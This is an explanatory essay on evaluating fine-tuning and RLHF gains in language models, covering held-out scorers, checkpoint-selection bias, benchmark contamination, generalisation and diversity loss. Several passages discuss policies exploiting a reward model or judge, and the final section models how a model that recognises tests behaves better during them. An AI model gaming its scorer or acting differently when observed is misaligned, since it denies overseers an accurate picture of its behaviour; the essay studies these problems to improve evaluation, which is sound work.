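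A developer who can't afford that can still test the extrapolation by using results from the smaller sizes to predict the gain at the next larger size, and recording that prediction before training the larger model. If the measured gain differs from the prediction by more than the variation between runs can explain, results from the smaller models don't reliably predict the gain at the size the developer plans to release.

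## What must be held out from training and tuning?

A gain that appears in every run and at every model size may still be limited to the prompts, judge or task that the developer used during training or tuning. Developers can hold out four things, and holding out each one prevents a different mistake.

| Held out | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The model improved in general, when it only learned answers to prompts it had seen |
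| Scorer: a reward model, judge or group of people with no part in training | The responses got better, when the policy only learned to exploit one scorer's errors |
| Task or user population | The improvement carries over to other work and other people, when it is limited to one kind of request |
| Final test, opened once | The model beats its baseline by the measured amount, when the developer kept whatever scored best on that test |

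Studies often hold out one of these without the others. *PragReST* (2026), a paper on training models to understand implied meaning, held out the prompts but not the scorer when selecting a checkpoint. The researchers generated new questions, discarded any that also appeared in the training data, graded every checkpoint on the same remaining set and kept the best. But the judge that graded the answers had also supplied the training reward, so this step would have favoured a checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge. The researchers then tested the chosen checkpoint on four benchmarks that shared no items with the selection set. Anthropic's experiment with reward models fitted to separate halves of the data held out the scorer, though both halves came from the same labelling project.

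### Choosing a checkpoint

A training run usually saves many checkpoints, and the developer keeps one. If the developer chooses the checkpoint that scores highest on the test prompts, that score will be higher than the checkpoint's true performance, as with the best of several runs.

Suppose training achieved nothing, so that each of 20 checkpoints has a true win rate of 50% against the starting model. With 500 test prompts, each measured win rate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{500} \approx 2.2$ percentage points. If the 20 errors are independent, the highest measured win rate is on average 1.87 standard errors above 50%, or 54.2%. The chance that at least one checkpoint appears significantly better than the starting model in a two-sided test at the 5% level is $1-0.975^{20} \approx 40\%$.

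The errors would be independent if each checkpoint had its own prompts. In practice, developers test all the checkpoints on the same prompts, and neighbouring checkpoints write similar responses, so they share much of their error. The shared part moves every score up or down together and gives no checkpoint an advantage. If any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$ and each has a standard error of $\sigma$, the expected bias from choosing the best of 20 is

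$$1.87\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

| Correlation between checkpoints' errors | Expected bias with 500 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points |
| 0.8 | 1.9 points |
| 0.95 | 0.9 points |

Measuring the chosen checkpoint on a separate set of prompts removes the bias. In this example, its expected score there is the correct 50%.

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) describe a way to measure the bias directly. They split the test items in half, choose a checkpoint using one half, and calculate its lead over the final checkpoint on each half. The bias is the lead on the half used for selection minus the lead on the other half, averaged over 200 random splits.

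They also tested whether selecting a checkpoint is worthwhile. In their supervised fine-tuning runs, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points, which suggests that choosing well could raise scores a lot. The table shows how much three selection rules gained over keeping the final checkpoint, measured on separate test questions. The rules used about 310 held-out examples for mathematics and 1,024 for common-sense questions.

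| Selection rule | Mathematics, 60 runs (95% interval) | Common sense, 12 runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +0.01 points (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 points (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints' answers | +0.15 points (−0.08 to 0.37) | +0.12 points (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Lowest loss on reference answers | −0.70 points (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 points (−1.38 to −0.26) |

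Chang and colleagues rightly treat the intervals that include zero as inconclusive about whether there was a gain, but the upper limits are all below 0.4 points, so any average gain in runs like these was small. Selecting a checkpoint on too few examples was worse than using the final one. With only 32 examples, the accuracy rule did about 0.3 points worse in mathematics and 0.8 points worse on common sense.

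The evidence from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is similar but weaker. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three models with up to a billion parameters, saving ten checkpoints per run and using three seeds. When they trained on GSM8K and tested on four other sets of problems, the checkpoint with the best validation reward beat the last checkpoint in six of 12 comparisons. The checkpoint chosen by their rule, which uses the training reward on the questions where the model is least certain, beat it in eight. If each comparison were a coin toss, a rule would win eight or more 19% of the time, so this is weak support for their claim that the rule consistently finds better checkpoints.

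Checkpoint selection probably matters more in RLHF, because overoptimisation can make the final checkpoint much worse than an earlier one, as happened with one of Raychev and colleagues' policies. A developer who expects overoptimisation should select among checkpoints, using several hundred prompts and a scorer that training did not use.

### Contaminated benchmarks

Public benchmarks are hard to hold out because their questions may be in the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data or both. If a model has seen 10% of a test's questions and answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest, its score is 3.5 points too high.

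Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning may not cancel this error. The starting model may have memorised answers that it rarely gives under the test's prompt, and fine-tuning may teach it the format in which it recalls them. The gain would look like better reasoning. This was one suspicion about Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening words.

Searching the training data for exact copies of test questions finds only some of the overlap. Chang and colleagues trained on a collection that includes several variants of the same mathematics question. Their 305 held-out examples for GSM8K came from 244 original questions, so a random split could have put one variant in the training set and another in the held-out set. They therefore assigned all variants of a question to the same set. Developers should do the same with preference data, where several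 comparisons often share a prompt.

Newly written questions are the best protection. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, evaluated chat models that other researchers had trained, so they generated new instructions to ensure that nobody had used them for training or model selection. Even a new test set becomes a little more like a selection set each time the developer changes the recipe after seeing a test score. Chang and colleagues fixed the plan for their common-sense experiment before training and chose every checkpoint before looking at the test results. Their mathematics analysis lacks this protection because it reused finished runs.

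### When training on the test set hardly helps

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on the test questions gave almost no advantage, although it should give a large, unfair one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, on either a benchmark's training set or its test set. The table gives test accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

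| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained on training set | Trained on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

They measure the advantage as a share of the higher score:

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test-trained}} - P_{\text{train-trained}}}{P_{\text{test-trained}}}.$$

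This "oracle performance gap" was at most about 1% with reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning on MATH, it was 35%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% after training on the test set and 42.0% after training on worked solutions from the training set. Reinforcement learning also produced small gaps with a Llama model and in other subjects.

Training on the test set isn't an upper limit for reinforcement learning, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that these benchmarks can't reliably distinguish further progress is too strong. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. If the model never solves a problem, all its responses get the same reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing about that problem. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model on the answer. The benchmarks also distinguished between training recipes.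 The 3-billion-parameter model scored 83.0% on GSM8K after training on a tenth of the training set, no better than before training, and 87.0% after training on all of it.

The result is better evidence that this kind of training memorises few answers. But Chen and colleagues' intervals cover ten evaluations of each model, not repeated training runs. At both model sizes, their starting scores on HeadQA are also identical to those they list elsewhere for supervised fine-tuning on the test set. This may be a copying error, so the large gain on HeadQA is uncertain.

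For RLHF, a small gap between scores on training prompts and new prompts would be even less reassuring. A policy that has learned to exploit its reward model by writing long lists will do so on new prompts too, so detecting this requires a held-out scorer.

### Do gains carry over to new tasks?

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They trained one set of models to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction-following chat models, the familiar test was the newly generated instructions, and the unfamiliar tests were AlpacaEval (a public collection of requests) and a new set of multi-step instructions. They tuned learning rates only on data like the training data, so they did not use the unfamiliar tests to choose a model.

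GPT-4 judged RLHF's outputs better than SFT's on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In summarisation, RLHF scored higher overall, but all three methods' scores fell by about the same amount when the inputs changed to news. On instructions, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5% higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar requests, and its score against reference answers dropped much less than SFT's on instructions with several steps.

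The human check is less convincing. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time. Human labellers preferred each to the reference 30% of the time. Kirk and colleagues call the agreement between GPT-4 and the labellers good, and it was 72% to 74% on individual comparisons, but the human labels show no advantage for RLHF on news. Twenty-five articles are too few to rule one out.

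Later studies of reinforcement learning give results that seem to conflict. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with SFT on the same data, using two Qwen models. The models trained by reinforcement learning did well across many subjects, while those trained by SFT sometimes lost general abilities. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), small models were trained by reinforcement learning to work out what other people believe, and they improved greatly on the tests they trained on. On a held-out test of the same skill, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. In the worst case, training on one dataset reduced accuracy on another from 27% to 14.5%.

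These findings are compatible because the two studies used different baselines. A method can generalise better than SFT without improving on the starting model, so a test on a new task should include both as baselines.

Chen and colleagues measured how gains change with distance from the training data. They trained on 2,000 similar problems and built five test sets that were increasingly different from them.

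| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 points | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 points | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models is good evidence that the benefit shrinks with distance. The losses at the far end are less certain, because each test set has only 80 problems, so a 2.5-point change is two problems. If training changed the result on a fifth of the problems, the standard error would be about 5 points.

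Theory offers little help with unfamiliar tasks. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) extends the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule from the reward model to the trained policy, but its proof requires a linear reward model and training data that adequately cover the relevant features. The training data may not adequately cover the features relevant to an unfamiliar task.

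### Less varied responses

Diversity showed the clearest loss in Kirk and colleagues' study. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed in wording and meaning. They also compared summaries of different posts. The table gives results for their largest OPT models, with 6.7 billion parameters. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Measure | Same post, RLHF | Same post, SFT | Different posts, RLHF | Different posts, SFT |
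|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

After RLHF, the model gave nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts remained as varied as the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues found a small loss of variety between posts in LLaMA and in smaller OPT models, and took it as evidence that RLHF pushes models towards one style whatever the prompt. The largest OPT model's results don't support that claim on these two measures. Raising the KL penalty reduced variety further.

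*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-word predictions and of whole responses differently. Developers should therefore measure diversity after each stage, using several responses to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between their chat models, but suspected their measures don't work well on long answers.

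### Other losses

Training can improve the answers that people compare but make the model worse in other ways. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on other tasks, and notes that mixing pretraining text into RLHF can reduce it substantially. It also warns that models may lose their calibration, meaning their confidence no longer matches how often they are right.

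| Possible loss | How to check |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Ask questions with known answers, and check the claims in a sample of long responses |
| Calibration | Group answers by the model's stated or measured confidence and compare it with the share that are correct |
| Refusals | Use harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar, and report both refusal rates |
| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | Ask each question with and without a user's mistaken opinion, and count how often the answer changes to match |
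| Diversity | Sample several responses to each prompt and compare their wording and meaning |

The starting model needs the same checks, since it may already have had the problem. Chen and colleagues, for instance, gave their trained models mathematics problems with an invented rule, such as a new order of operations. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems. Their comparison includes only trained models, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

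### Why "no significant loss" needs its own calculation

A real loss, like a real difference between methods, can fail to reach statistical significance. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model scores 3.1 points below another on 164 programming problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 points worse to 1.0 point better.

To show that training did little harm, a developer needs only a one-sided version of the equivalence test, with the largest acceptable loss as the margin $m$. Suppose each response is either good or bad, and the trained and starting models get different results on a share $d$ of the prompts. If training causes no real loss, the number of prompts needed for 90% power in a test at the 5% level is

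$$n = (1.645+1.28)^2\,\frac{d}{m^2} \approx \frac{8.6\,d}{m^2}.$$

| Share of prompts with different results | To rule out a loss of 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 | 1,070 | 4,280 |
| 10% | 340 | 2,140 | 8,560 |
| 20% | 690 | 4,280 | 17,100 |

By contrast, an ordinary significance test on 200 prompts, with results differing on 10% of them, would miss a real 3-point loss nearly three-quarters of the time.

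A developer who claims no important loss on any of five properties must pass all five tests. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because one failure defeats the claim. But if the tests are independent and each has 90% power, a harmless training run has a 41% chance of failing at least one. Raising the chance of passing all five to 90% takes about 1.6 times as many prompts per test.

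### When a model recognises the test

Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If a model gives no harmful responses to 3,000 independent prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% (at 95% confidence), or 1,000 harmful responses per million requests. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use.

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so a good score may not reflect how it usually behaves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

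Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at a fixed rate $r$. If it recognises a share $a$ of tests, the measured misbehaviour rate is $r(1-a)$. Raising $a$ from 2% to 20.6% would then reduce the measured rate by 19%, even though the model's behaviour outside tests had not changed. Adding prompts or training runs would not correct this error, because every run could learn to recognise the same tests.

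Developers can reduce the problem by drawing test prompts from real use and by checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test. Neither precaution fully solves it, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Claims that training made a model honest or safe are therefore less certain than claims about which summaries people prefer, even with large tests and new prompts.
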